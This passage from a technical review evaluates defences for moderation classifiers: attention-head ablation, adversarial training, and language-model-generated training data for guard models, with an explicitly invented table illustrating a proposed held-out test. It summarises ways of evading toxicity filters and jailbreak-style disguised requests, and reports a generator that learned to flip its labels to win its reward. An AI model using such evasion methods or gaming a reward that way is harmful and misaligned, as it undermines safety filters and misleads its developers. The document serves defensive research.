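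*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Jigsaw comments, uses the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking that avoids the problem of balance. Bespalov and colleagues also reported it for their tweet classifier. Changing the proportion of toxic comments doesn't systematically change it, and a classifier that gives every comment the same score gets 0.5 instead of 92%. It could also show whether a classifier had become worse at telling the classes apart or only needed a new threshold. A service would still have to check the error rates at the threshold it uses.

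### One head or many?

An attention head determines, for each word, which other words the model draws information from. The usual versions of BERT and RoBERTa have 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and measured how the model's errors changed on clean and on adversarial text. They called a head "crucial" if removing it hurt performance on clean text and "vulnerable" if removing it helped on adversarial text. They picked the vulnerable heads using one set of adversarial examples and confirmed on another set that removing them helped.

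On their account, a classifier trained on Jigsaw relies heavily on a single head, so the attack only has to exploit that one. Switching off that head does little harm to clean accuracy, whereas augmentation disturbs the whole model. A classifier trained on ToxiGen relies on many heads, so no single head is worth removing, and augmentation can improve the whole circuit without harming clean accuracy.

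If that is right, the first head should account for most of the achievable gain on Jigsaw but not on ToxiGen. The table shows accuracy on adversarial examples that were not used to choose the heads.

| Model and dataset | One head off | Two heads off | Five heads off | One-head result as a share of the five-head result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.9% | 65.7% | 84.7% | 60% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 71.6% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 93% |
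| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.1% | 24.0% | 33.4% | 69% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 24.0% | 32.0% | 39.7% | 60% |

Only RoBERTa on Jigsaw clearly shows a bottleneck. BERT's gain was less concentrated in a few heads on Jigsaw than on ToxiGen. The ToxiGen results do give the account some support, because even five heads recovered no more than 40%, so the rest of the vulnerability may well be spread over many other heads.

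Part of the difference between the results on the two datasets comes from their mix of toxic and non-toxic examples. With two heads turned off, BERT's accuracy on adversarial examples was 42 points higher on Jigsaw than on ToxiGen, and RoBERTa's was 43 points higher. When half of the examples in both sets were toxic, the gains differed by only 12 points for BERT and 16 for RoBERTa. The extra benefit on Jigsaw therefore depends largely on the many false alarms in its attack pool.

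Llama Guard 2 is another counterexample. On ToxiGen, switching off one of its 1,024 heads raised its accuracy on adversarial examples from 3.3% to 40.6%, and switching off four more added only three points. That looks like a bottleneck, though ToxiGen is supposed not to have one. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't include Llama Guard in the comparison with augmentation, so its result can't be used to tell whether a concentrated vulnerability leads to a large drop in performance on unaltered text.

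That link is the weakest part of the explanation. It rests on four combinations of model and dataset, of which two had a clean cost and two didn't, and any difference between Jigsaw and ToxiGen would separate them equally well. There are plenty:

- People wrote the comments, while a language model wrote the statements, which average about 90 characters.
- Hartvigsen and colleagues report that 98.2% of ToxiGen contains no profanity or slurs. News comments can include both, and they give a classifier an easy signal to rely on.
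- Every ToxiGen statement was meant to concern one of 13 groups, while news comments can be about anything.
- ToxiGen's labels come from the prompts that GPT-3 received. In a check of 125 statements produced by the usual method, human raters agreed with the label for 95.2% of the harmless ones but only 67.7% of the toxic ones.

A classifier that always agreed with those raters would score only about 81% against the prompt labels, less than BERT's 83%. Some of the accuracy on such data therefore comes from predicting which prompt GPT-3 received, so a classifier could get worse at recognizing toxicity without a visible drop in clean accuracy.

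A better test of the explanation would keep the dataset fixed. Researchers could train several classifiers on Jigsaw comments, measure how concentrated the vulnerability is in each, and check whether those with more concentrated vulnerability lose more performance on unaltered comments after augmentation. They could also use a balanced sample of Jigsaw comments to see whether that loss remains.

### Old examples, new models

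Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the defended models on adversarial examples made against the original models, and did not attack the defended models again. Their log of retraining on ToxiGen is consistent with this. Every exact percentage for BERT equals a whole number of correct answers out of 512, and every one for RoBERTa equals a whole number out of 450, as one would expect from two fixed test sets.

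Examples made against one model often failed on another here too. On ToxiGen, the examples that had fooled BERT fooled Llama Guard 2 only 14.6% of the time, and those that had fooled RoBERTa only 8.3%. But when Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked Llama Guard directly, they succeeded on 80.45% of 2,000 statements. The earlier examples failed because they were made against other models, and Llama Guard was no more robust than the others in any useful sense.

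The fixed test probably favours retraining over switching off heads, because retraining may stop some old examples from working for reasons unrelated to the augmentation. When Si and colleagues changed only the random seed, BERT's accuracy on a fixed set of short film reviews rose from 5.7% to about 45%. The attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but that gain is as large as the 35.0% and 38.7% on ToxiGen. The comparison lacks a control model retrained only on clean ToxiGen statements.

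Switching off heads leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it doesn't benefit from a new seed. But the heads were selected because removing them helped against this attack on the intact model. An attacker who ran the same search on the modified model might find examples that work through other heads. The benefit carried over to held-out examples, but those came from the same attack on the same intact model, so they don't rule this out.

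Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that future systems could monitor the vulnerable heads and switch them off only when an input seems adversarial. That could avoid the extra misses on clean comments if the system can tell an altered harmless comment from a truly toxic one. This may be difficult on Jigsaw, because heads that detect toxicity should respond strongly to both.

### Why gradient-based training may have collapsed

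Gradient-based training of text classifiers goes back to Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. For embeddings $s$ and label $y$, it computes the direction $g$ in which the log-probability of the correct label rises fastest, and then moves the embeddings a fixed distance $\epsilon$ the other way:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s;\theta)$$

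The model then learns to give $s + r_{\text{adv}}$ the original label. One such step takes far less computation than searching over altered sentences, but the shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real words. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and explicitly did not intend it as a defence against an adversary.

This training collapsed on Jigsaw. The concentrated structure of the Jigsaw classifiers may be the cause, but single-step training can also fail for reasons unrelated to moderation. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which an image classifier learns to resist the single-step changes used in training but not an attack that takes many small steps. One of their models had 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a many-step attack. Starting each training step from a random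 point instead of the unaltered image kept clean accuracy about the same, at 85.3%, and raised accuracy under attack to 44.0%.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga's experiment has the same mismatch, with one step in training and many in the attack. If catastrophic overfitting caused the collapse, a random starting point or a smaller step might prevent it. The result would then be evidence against one way of running the method, not against gradient-based training on comments in general. But Wong and colleagues worked only with images, and their explanation can't by itself account for a difference between the two datasets because nothing in it is specific to Jigsaw. Testing the classifier during training with both single-step and many-step attacks would help identify the cause, because in catastrophic overfitting accuracy stays high under single-step attacks but drops to nearly zero under many-step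 ones.

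## Writing new training examples with language models: Roblox Guard

The text experiments so far altered existing examples. A developer can also have a language model write new ones from a description of the rules. Roblox did this for Roblox Guard 1.0, a model that checks the requests sent to a language model and the answers that come back. Adding the generated examples to the training data raised Roblox Guard's F1 score from 20.3% to 79.6% on Roblox's own benchmark, and by a median of 4.3 percentage points on eleven outside benchmarks.

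Much of the large gain probably comes from learning Roblox's particular rules. The experiment didn't compare clean text with altered versions of it, so it provides little evidence about robustness to transformations.

### New examples instead of altered ones

A transformed example keeps its label, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(t(x), y)$. A generated example has no original to take its label from. A generator $G$ writes it from a policy $p$, and a judge $J$ then labels it:

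$$x' \sim G(p), \qquad y' = J(x', p)$$

A language model can vary the wording, topic and label of the examples it writes. This lets developers cover kinds of harm that are missing from their data, which misspelling existing examples can't do. But the labels are only as accurate as the judge, and the generated text may not resemble what people write. In *ToxiGAN* (2026), text generated directly by language models improved toxicity classifiers less consistently than existing text that had been paraphrased or translated into another language and back.

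### How Roblox made its training data

Roblox (2025) built the model for a service that lets game developers generate text inside their games, for example for a character that players can talk to. It is separate from the company's voice classifier. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe three stages of data generation:

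1. A language model receives Roblox's policy and writes requests meant to get another model to break it.
2. Three other models answer these requests.
3. Larger models judge whether each answer breaks the policy.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a reference for the judges. It caught 90.4% of the violations human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless answers. The paper doesn't give the judges' own error rates. If they were about as accurate as GPT-4o, nearly one label in ten would be wrong, similar to the share in TaeBench's unfiltered data.

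The pipeline produced 173,831 examples, or 45% of the 384,233 used in training. The rest came from the public datasets Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails. About 66% of the generated examples were violations, compared with 47% of the public ones.

These datasets define harm differently. The researchers kept each dataset's categories and included them in the instructions, so that the model would learn to apply whatever rules it received. They also varied the instructions and the order in which the model had to give its verdict, the category of harm and an explanation. These variations change the format of the task but not the text the model has to judge, so there is no particular reason to expect them to help with disguised words.

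### With and without the generated examples

To measure the effect of the generated data, the researchers trained a second model on the public data alone. Both versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, and used the same training settings. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Text judged | Without generated data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roblox's own** | | | |
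| RobloxGuard-Eval | Answers | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| **Same sources as the public training data** | | | |
| Aegis 1.0 | Requests | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Requests | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Answers | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| WildGuard | Requests | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| WildGuard | Answers | 68.3% | 80.6% |
| BeaverTails | Answers | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| **Other sources** | | | |
| OpenAI Moderation | Requests | 49.2% | 70.3% |
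| SimpleSafetyTests | Requests | 100% | 100% |
| ToxicChat | Requests | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| XSTest | Requests | 77.1% | 86.4% |
| SafeRLHF | Answers | 64.5% | 69.9% |
| HarmBench | Answers | No valid output | 85.7% |

The generated data didn't lower the score on any benchmark. It raised the score by 4.3 points on ToxicChat, which is the most useful of the outside tests for judging performance on human writing because it consists of real requests to chatbots.

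Both versions used the same base model, so these differences must have another explanation, which could be the amount of training. Both versions apparently went through their data three times, so the one without generated examples had about 45% less training. The researchers didn't train a version with extra public data to make up the difference.

Part of the gain may also have come from learning to answer in the right format. The model trained only on public data produced no valid output on HarmBench, and it may have produced unusable answers on other benchmarks too. The paper doesn't report how many answers were valid on those benchmarks.

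The researchers also tried removing the explanations and the varied formats. Without explanations, F1 fell by 4.4 points on Aegis 2.0 answers but rose by 2.7 on RobloxGuard-Eval. With a single fixed format, F1 fell by 3.0 points on XSTest and rose by 1.1 on RobloxGuard-Eval. Differences this small may be ordinary variation between training runs.

### How close the test was to the training data

RobloxGuard-Eval was partly independent of the training data. Employees wrote the benchmark's requests while trying to make a language model misbehave, and policy experts labelled the model's answers. For the training data, language models wrote the requests and labelled the answers. But in both cases a language model wrote the text that Roblox Guard classified, and the benchmark contains no messages from Roblox's users.

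The generator also worked from the same policy that the experts used for labelling, which covers content such as political figures and attempts to direct users to other platforms. Publicly available safety datasets often label such content as harmless, so a model trained only on them would miss it even when it is clearly worded. Nandwana and colleagues describe the result on their benchmark as robustness achieved without "any task-specific tuning". This claim is hard to accept because 45% of the training examples came from a pipeline built around that policy.

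### False positives on harmless text

The paper reports only F1 for Roblox Guard, but the size of its benchmark puts limits on the error rates. RobloxGuard-Eval has 892 violations and 1,980 harmless examples. If a model catches $c$ violations and wrongly flags $f$ harmless examples, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{892 + c + f}$$

An F1 of 20.3% means the model trained without generated data caught between 11% and 36% of the violations. The model trained with generated data must have caught at least 66%, so it missed far fewer, whatever happened to false positives. But its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 23%, and the other model's could be almost anything. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 47%, more than twice the score of the model trained without generated data.

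XSTest comes closest to a direct test of false positives, because it includes harmless requests that sound dangerous as well as unsafe ones. Training on the generated data raised F1 on XSTest by 9.3 points, which may reflect fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both. Roblox Guard still scored 86.4%, lower than five of the six other models in the comparison, the best of which scored 94.9%.

### More generated data isn't always better

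At Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of generated data in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They trained a small classifier of requests to AI systems with up to a million extra examples, some paraphrased and the rest newly written by language models. On ToxicChat, F1 rose from 49% to 59% with 100,000 extra examples but was only 55% with a million. It reached 77% when they kept only the extra examples that resembled a small set of real ToxicChat requests. This makes it less likely that volume alone explains Roblox's results, though Roblox used a much larger model and different data.

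The Apple team also tried a form of adversarial training, rewarding the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The generator learned to write harmless requests when prompted for unsafe ones and vice versa, so the classifier trained on wrong labels. The classifier's F1 on ToxicChat was 69% before it trained on any of the generator's examples and 47% after two rounds of this procedure.

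### Tests on posts that people wrote

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested generated data on hate speech written by people. Eight language models wrote short monologues about 34 social groups in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, and six automatic judges labelled the monologues. A majority of human annotators agreed with the judges on 87% of a sample of 400.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing hate speech and toxicity detectors on 67,452 of these examples, half of them hateful. The table shows results on the benchmark that language models wrote and, separately, the average F1 score on the three that people wrote.

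| Detector | Text written by language models | Text written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4% → 86.8% | 69.6% → 71.6% |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1% → 87.1% | 69.1% → 69.8% |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4% → 87.8% | 73.8% → 73.8% |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7% → 87.1% | 77.1% → 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% → 85.8% | 68.2% → 75.9% |

The four existing detectors improved by an average of 8.3 points on machine-written text and about half a point on human-written text. Cardiff-RoBERTa's score on one set of tweets fell from 90.8% to 84.6%. The paper's overall averages combine all four benchmarks, which makes the improvement look broader than it was.

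Llama-3.1-8B, which is also Roblox Guard's base model, improved by almost eight points on both kinds of text. But it had not been trained to detect hate speech before, so part of its gain comes from learning the task for the first time. Generated data seems much more useful to a model that is new to the task than to one already trained on human posts.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of variety separately from the number of examples, which isn't possible with Roblox's comparison. With 10,000 examples about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised the average F1 on human-written posts from 67.3% to 72.3%. These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives different overall averages but also reports a gain.

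Generated examples helped existing detectors more when the subject was new. Training on 540 examples about recent topics, such as masks and vaccines, raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 on a benchmark of such topics from 61.1% to 72.7%. This improved topic coverage, but the paper doesn't report testing the detectors on altered versions of posts they had already caught.

### Specialized topics and disguised requests

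In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Roblox Guard for requests about finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests based on 2,646 technical terms, using summaries from Wikipedia. The researchers then retrained the model several times, leaving out a different source of data each time. The table gives F1 scores on requests.

| Training data | Specialized benchmark | Average of public benchmarks |
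|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Without the specialized data | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Without the human-written data | 93.4% | 81.3% |

The specialized data added 8.0 points on a benchmark generated by the same process, but only 0.6 on the public benchmarks. The human-written data helped more on the public benchmarks. There was also more of it, which may explain some of the difference there.

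Choi and colleagues separately tested jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. On jailbreaks about the three fields, ExpGuard did only marginally better than WildGuard, an earlier model without the specialized training. After the researchers added just 270 jailbreaks to ExpGuard's training data, it clearly outperformed all the other models tested. Training on jailbreaks apparently improved robustness more than training on the specialized topics did. However, the added examples came from one of the four attack methods used in the test, and the paper shows the results only as a chart.

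### Adding alterations to generated text

Developers can also generate new examples and then transform them. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) at the software company ServiceNow generated safe and unsafe text, then added typing errors, character substitutions, paraphrases and changes of word order. One part of the paper describes the training data as entirely synthetic, but the abstract also mentions open data.

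Across eleven public safety benchmarks, AprielGuard caught 89% of unsafe content and flagged 11% of harmless content. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5% of harmless content but caught 68% of unsafe content. These results don't show whether the added noise made AprielGuard more robust, because the researchers didn't train a version without it or report a test on the same text with and without typing errors. Llama Guard 3 also differs from AprielGuard in its base model and training data.

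Roblox (2025) combined the two methods in a classifier that detects attempts to share or request personal information in chat. Language models wrote examples of rare requests and unusual wording. Moderators also tried to get past the classifier, language models generated variations on their attempts, and the company added the variations that the classifier missed to its training data. On real English chat, the classifier caught 98% of conversations containing such attempts, at a 1% false-positive rate. This is better evidence that the classifier works in practice than a test on generated text would be, because users wrote the messages. But Roblox did not publish results for a classifier trained without the generated examples or the missed variations, so it is unknown how much either helped.

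## When the test alteration was not in the training data

A developer can only retrain a classifier on alterations that somebody has thought of, so the retrained classifier also needs to be tested on kinds of alteration that were not in its training data. Moderation researchers have rarely done this. The MTAM experiment did not hold out any transformations from training, and ToxicTrap's "unseen" attack used a new search method but familiar kinds of change.

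Researchers have run such tests for longer in image recognition. Training on altered pictures usually helps with similar alterations and much less with dissimilar ones. On alterations chosen to be dissimilar, seven augmentation methods kept between an eighth and two thirds of the improvement they showed on the standard benchmark.

### What matching alterations leave unsolved

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and on tweets, with and without two kinds of alteration. One disguised words associated with toxicity by scrambling their letters, swapping in look-alike characters or misspelling them. These words came from a list of 50,000 that the researchers compiled from a separate set of comments. The other added distracting text by repeating harmless stretches of the same comment. Ten people rated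 200 comments and judged the original more toxic than the altered version only 14% of the time, so most of the altered comments kept their meaning.

The table gives the share of toxic items that BERT caught.

| Alterations in training | Alterations in the test | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| None | Disguised words | 60.8% | 31.3% |
| Disguised words | Disguised words | 69.7% | 52.9% |
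| None | Distracting text | 88.2% | 65.0% |
| Distracting text | Distracting text | 90.4% | 65.0% |
| None | Both | 60.4% | 34.2% |
| Both | Both | 76.5% | 44.6% |
| Both | None | 90.4% | 73.9% (possibly 63.9%) |

The researchers published no results for a classifier trained on disguised words and tested on distracting text, or the reverse. Whenever they trained BERT on altered text and tested it on altered text, they used the same type of alteration and the same list of words for both. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost under favourable conditions.

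The combined alterations cut BERT's detection of toxic Wikipedia comments by 31 percentage points, and training on the same alterations recovered 16 of them. On tweets, it recovered 10 of the 38 points lost. Four other classifiers also improved, but none regained its detection rate on clean data.

Part of BERT's gain on Wikipedia comments came from flagging more comments as toxic. The published F1 scores imply that its false-positive rate on altered harmless comments rose from about 4.4% to 7.6%, assuming that 9.5% of the test comments were toxic, as in the full dataset. But the area under the ROC curve also rose, from 0.901 to 0.940, so BERT also got better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones.

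Adversarial training slightly reduced performance on unaltered Wikipedia comments. The detection rate fell by one point, and the implied false-positive rate rose from about 7.9% to 9.1%. The effect on unaltered tweets is unclear because the paper reports a detection rate of 73.9% but describes it as an 11.4% drop from 72.1%. A drop of that size would give 63.9%, so the first digit may be a misprint. If so, detection fell by eight points.

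Kurita and colleagues point out that adversaries can easily change their list of words. They also cite a machine translation experiment by Belinkov and Bisk, in which training on artificial errors helped with similar artificial errors but not with the errors people naturally make.

### Two kinds of noise that look alike to people

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested image classifiers on distortions left out of their training. The networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog and car, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that distortion, often by a wide margin.

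Training on one kind of noise didn't help with another. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount. People find the two rather similar. Networks trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

The researchers then trained two networks on every kind of distortion except one, leaving out uniform noise in one case and salt-and-pepper noise in the other. Each network did well on the distortions in its training data but got only 11% to 14% of pictures right with the missing noise, even though it had trained on the other, similar kind of noise. A network trained on the missing noise scored over 70%.

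Training on one kind of alteration can also improve accuracy on others. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) continued training a network that could already recognize ordinary photographs, adding random noise to half of the images. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 alterations. On the alterations other than noise, such as blur, fog and compression, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after).

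Rusak and colleagues note that the 2018 experiment used far stronger noise, which may be why it found no such benefit. Their own result is probably slightly inflated, because they chose the noise strength based on results on the same benchmark. Even so, a gain of almost five points on alterations that didn't obviously resemble the training noise is hard to reconcile with the idea that augmentation helps only with the alterations used in training.

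Adversarial training on tiny calculated changes instead lowered accuracy on the same non-noise alterations, from 42.3% to 32.0%. The adversarially trained network was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, so much of this drop may be a general loss of accuracy.

### Measuring how similar two alterations are

To explain such mixed results, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) proposed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that augmentation helps with a new alteration to the extent that some training examples resemble it, whatever the training and test alterations are called.

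To measure resemblance, they used a network trained without the augmentations under study. Just before it gives an answer, such a network has turned the picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. The effect of an alteration $t$ is the average change it makes to those numbers:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if they change the numbers in similar ways. To compare a whole augmentation scheme with a test alteration, the researchers drew a large sample $A$ of training alterations and took the distance from the closest one to the average effect of the test alteration $c$:

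$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

They called this the minimal sample distance. A small experiment supports using the closest example instead of the average one. They trained networks on a mixture of noise and blur and tested them on the noise. Errors stayed low until almost none of the training images contained noise, so a few similar examples were enough, and the dissimilar ones did little harm.

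The researchers then compared 512 augmentation schemes, made by combining nine simple changes in every possible way. For 12 of 15 test alterations, schemes with a smaller distance had clearly lower error rates (a rank correlation above 0.6). The measure worked poorly for brightness. Training on overlaid copies of shifted images, which look blurred, helped with motion blur even though no training image had been given motion blur. Excluding an alteration from training therefore doesn't guarantee that the test images will look unlike the training images.

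If similarity explains the gains, they should be smaller on alterations unlike those used in training. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new alterations, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on one set as on the other. The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar alterations | Share of the improvement kept |
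|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of simple changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix (several changes overlaid) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment (changes made inside another network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Noise learned to fool the network, from Rusak and colleagues | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| Pictures redrawn in other styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
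| Noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

Every method lost some of its advantage on the new alterations, and noise in patches lost nearly all of it. The broader methods mostly kept more of theirs. Five other networks that didn't get their robustness mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop, so it's unlikely that the methods lost ground simply because the new alterations were harder.

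These percentages depend heavily on which ten alterations were tested, though. Without two of the ten, the error rates would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for noise in patches, hardly better than the 57.4% for standard training.

### What has changed since

Work from the past two years mostly fits this account. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that training on noise helps particularly with alterations that affect fine detail, as expected if similarity matters. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness.

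The comparison with people is out of date. According to *LAION-C* (2025), blur and digital damage are so common online that they are no longer new to models trained on web images. The benchmark uses stranger distortions instead, and the best models now outperform people even on those.

Many moderation classifiers start from a model trained on huge amounts of web text or recorded speech, so an alteration missing from the retraining data may have been common in the original training data. A good result on that alteration would still be useful to the service, but it would be weak evidence that the retraining generalizes.

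Many tests also hold out alterations that are similar to ones in the training data. *BIRD* (2025) trained models on 15 alterations, then used four new ones to test what those models passed on to other models. The four came from different categories: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The training data already contained three other kinds of noise. Such a test can show whether robustness extends to new alterations within a category, but not what happens when the whole category is missing from training.

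### Alterations that people wrote

The held-out alterations that matter most to a moderation service are the ones its users invent. Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences, including hateful comments, tweets and search queries. Their software grouped words that sound alike and are spelled almost alike, treating symbols as the letters they resemble. It didn't need a list of tricks in advance, so it could detect habits such as capitalizing part of a word for emphasis.

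The researchers then checked how many of the altered offensive words from three automatic attacks also appeared in real comments. For Reddit, they used five offensive words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they used over 3,000 words and 34 million comments.

| Source of the altered words | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
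| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% |
| Collected from people | 82.4% | 55.7% |

Hardly anybody uses most of the machine-made spellings. But a developer choosing training data needs to know how many of people's actual spellings an attack can produce. An attack that produced all of them, plus a thousand that nobody uses, would score badly in this table but might still make excellent training data.

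*NoisyHate*, the benchmark of altered toxic comments, also uses real-life alterations that people wrote and verified. It was built because algorithms may not reproduce every trait of human-written alterations.

The version of *NoisyHate* published in June 2025 at ICWSM, a conference on social media research, reports that these alterations differ from those in earlier machine-made datasets. Its abstract describes tests of whether software can normalize and understand the alterations, but doesn't mention retraining. The benchmark would be well suited to testing retraining if someone added harmless sentences altered in the same ways.

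Le and colleagues took people's altered spellings from a separate set of news comments and retrained BERT with them added to its training data. They then attacked the retrained model with spellings from their original collection. The table gives attack success rates across three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The last row is for a model that received only a code for how each word sounds.

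| Classifier | Attack with human spellings | Attack with human and TextBugger spellings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71–82% | 82–97% |
| BERT retrained on human spellings | 30–41% | 67–72% |
| Model that reads only sounds | 2–15% | 84–92% |

Retraining on human spellings cut the success of the first attack by about half. It helped much less once the attack could also use TextBugger's alterations, which were not in the training data. The model based on sound is an extreme case, since it almost completely resisted spellings that preserve a word's sound but had practically no defence against the others.

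These tests attacked the retrained models again, but only by trying to make toxic text look harmless. The paper doesn't report how often the retrained models flagged harmless text that had been altered.

### A proposed test: leave out one whole family

A developer could measure protection against new alterations by sorting the known ones into families, leaving one family out of training, testing on it, and repeating this for each family. The proposed design below applies this method to a voice classifier with four families: noise, pitch, echo and similar-sounding words. Its figures are invented.

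For each family $k$, the developer trains or reuses three versions of the classifier:

1. A control, trained on extra unaltered clips. Its miss rate on family $k$ is $m_0$.
2. A version trained on the other three families, with a miss rate of $m_{-k}$.
3. A version trained on all four families, with a miss rate of $m_{\text{all}}$.

All three use the same number of extra clips. The control matters because the Roblox classifier in the MTAM experiment may have improved partly by getting used to synthetic speech. The share of the possible gain that carries over to the missing family is

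$$g_k = \frac{m_0 - m_{-k}}{m_0 - m_{\text{all}}}$$

A value of 1 means that training on the other families worked as well as also including the missing one. A value of 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it did harm. If $m_0$ and $m_{\text{all}}$ are nearly equal, training on all the families brought almost no gain, so the ratio is meaningless.

| Family left out | Control misses | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Share carried over |
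|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 45% | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Pitch | 60% | 48% | 12% | 25% |
| Echo | 40% | 16% | 10% | 80% |
| Similar-sounding words | 80% | 78% | 20% | 3% |

A service with these results would not need to worry much about new kinds of echo, but it would have to watch for new wordplay, because its other training examples would give almost no protection against it. Neither fact would be visible from the average share of 40%.

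Most of the difficulty lies in drawing the families:

- **Noise** should include hiss, background sounds and music. Voice chat recordings already contain plenty of noise, so leaving it out of the augmentation doesn't make it new to the classifier. The developer could test separately on kinds of noise that are rare in the original recordings.
- **Pitch** should include any change of speed that also raises or lowers the voice, as well as voice changers.
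- **Echo** should include reverb and simulated rooms. If reverb stayed in training, the test would resemble the one in *BIRD*.
- **Similar-sounding words** replace exact homophones here, because words that sound identical produce the same audio and a classifier that works directly on sound couldn't tell them apart. Natural accents belong in a separate test for false positives. The version trained on all four families should also face different words in training and testing, or it may just memorize the substitutes.

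Exact homophones make sense as a family of alterations for text, or for a system that transcribes speech before classifying it. *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large dataset of Chinese homophones that a developer could use.

When developers hold a family of alterations out of the training data, they also have to remove clips that combine it with another family, such as clips with both noise and echo. They could also use the minimal sample distance to check how close the nearest remaining training example is to the held-out family. If it is very close, they need to redefine the families.

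Each version needs a threshold that gives the same false-positive rate on unaltered harmless speech, say 1%. Otherwise a version could seem to generalize just because it flags more clips. The developer should also apply the alteration missing from the training data to harmless clips and report how many each version flags.

The test needs far more clips than the 20 per class that MTAM used for most alterations. A developer would need about 350 harmful clips per version, each from a different recording, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 40%. Testing both versions on the same clips would reduce this number somewhat. The training takes less effort. It requires six runs (four that each leave out one family, one with all four families and one control), or 18 with three random seeds each.

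More clips can't make up for having only four families of alterations. Mintun and colleagues compare alterations to a dataset, with some for training and others for testing, and even the 15 in ImageNet-C would be a very small dataset. They recommend making choices on one set of alterations and running the final test on a separate, dissimilar set. A developer who keeps adjusting the augmentation until the classifier does well on the left-out families is in effect training on them. The developer should therefore keep at least one further family unused until all the adjustments are finished.
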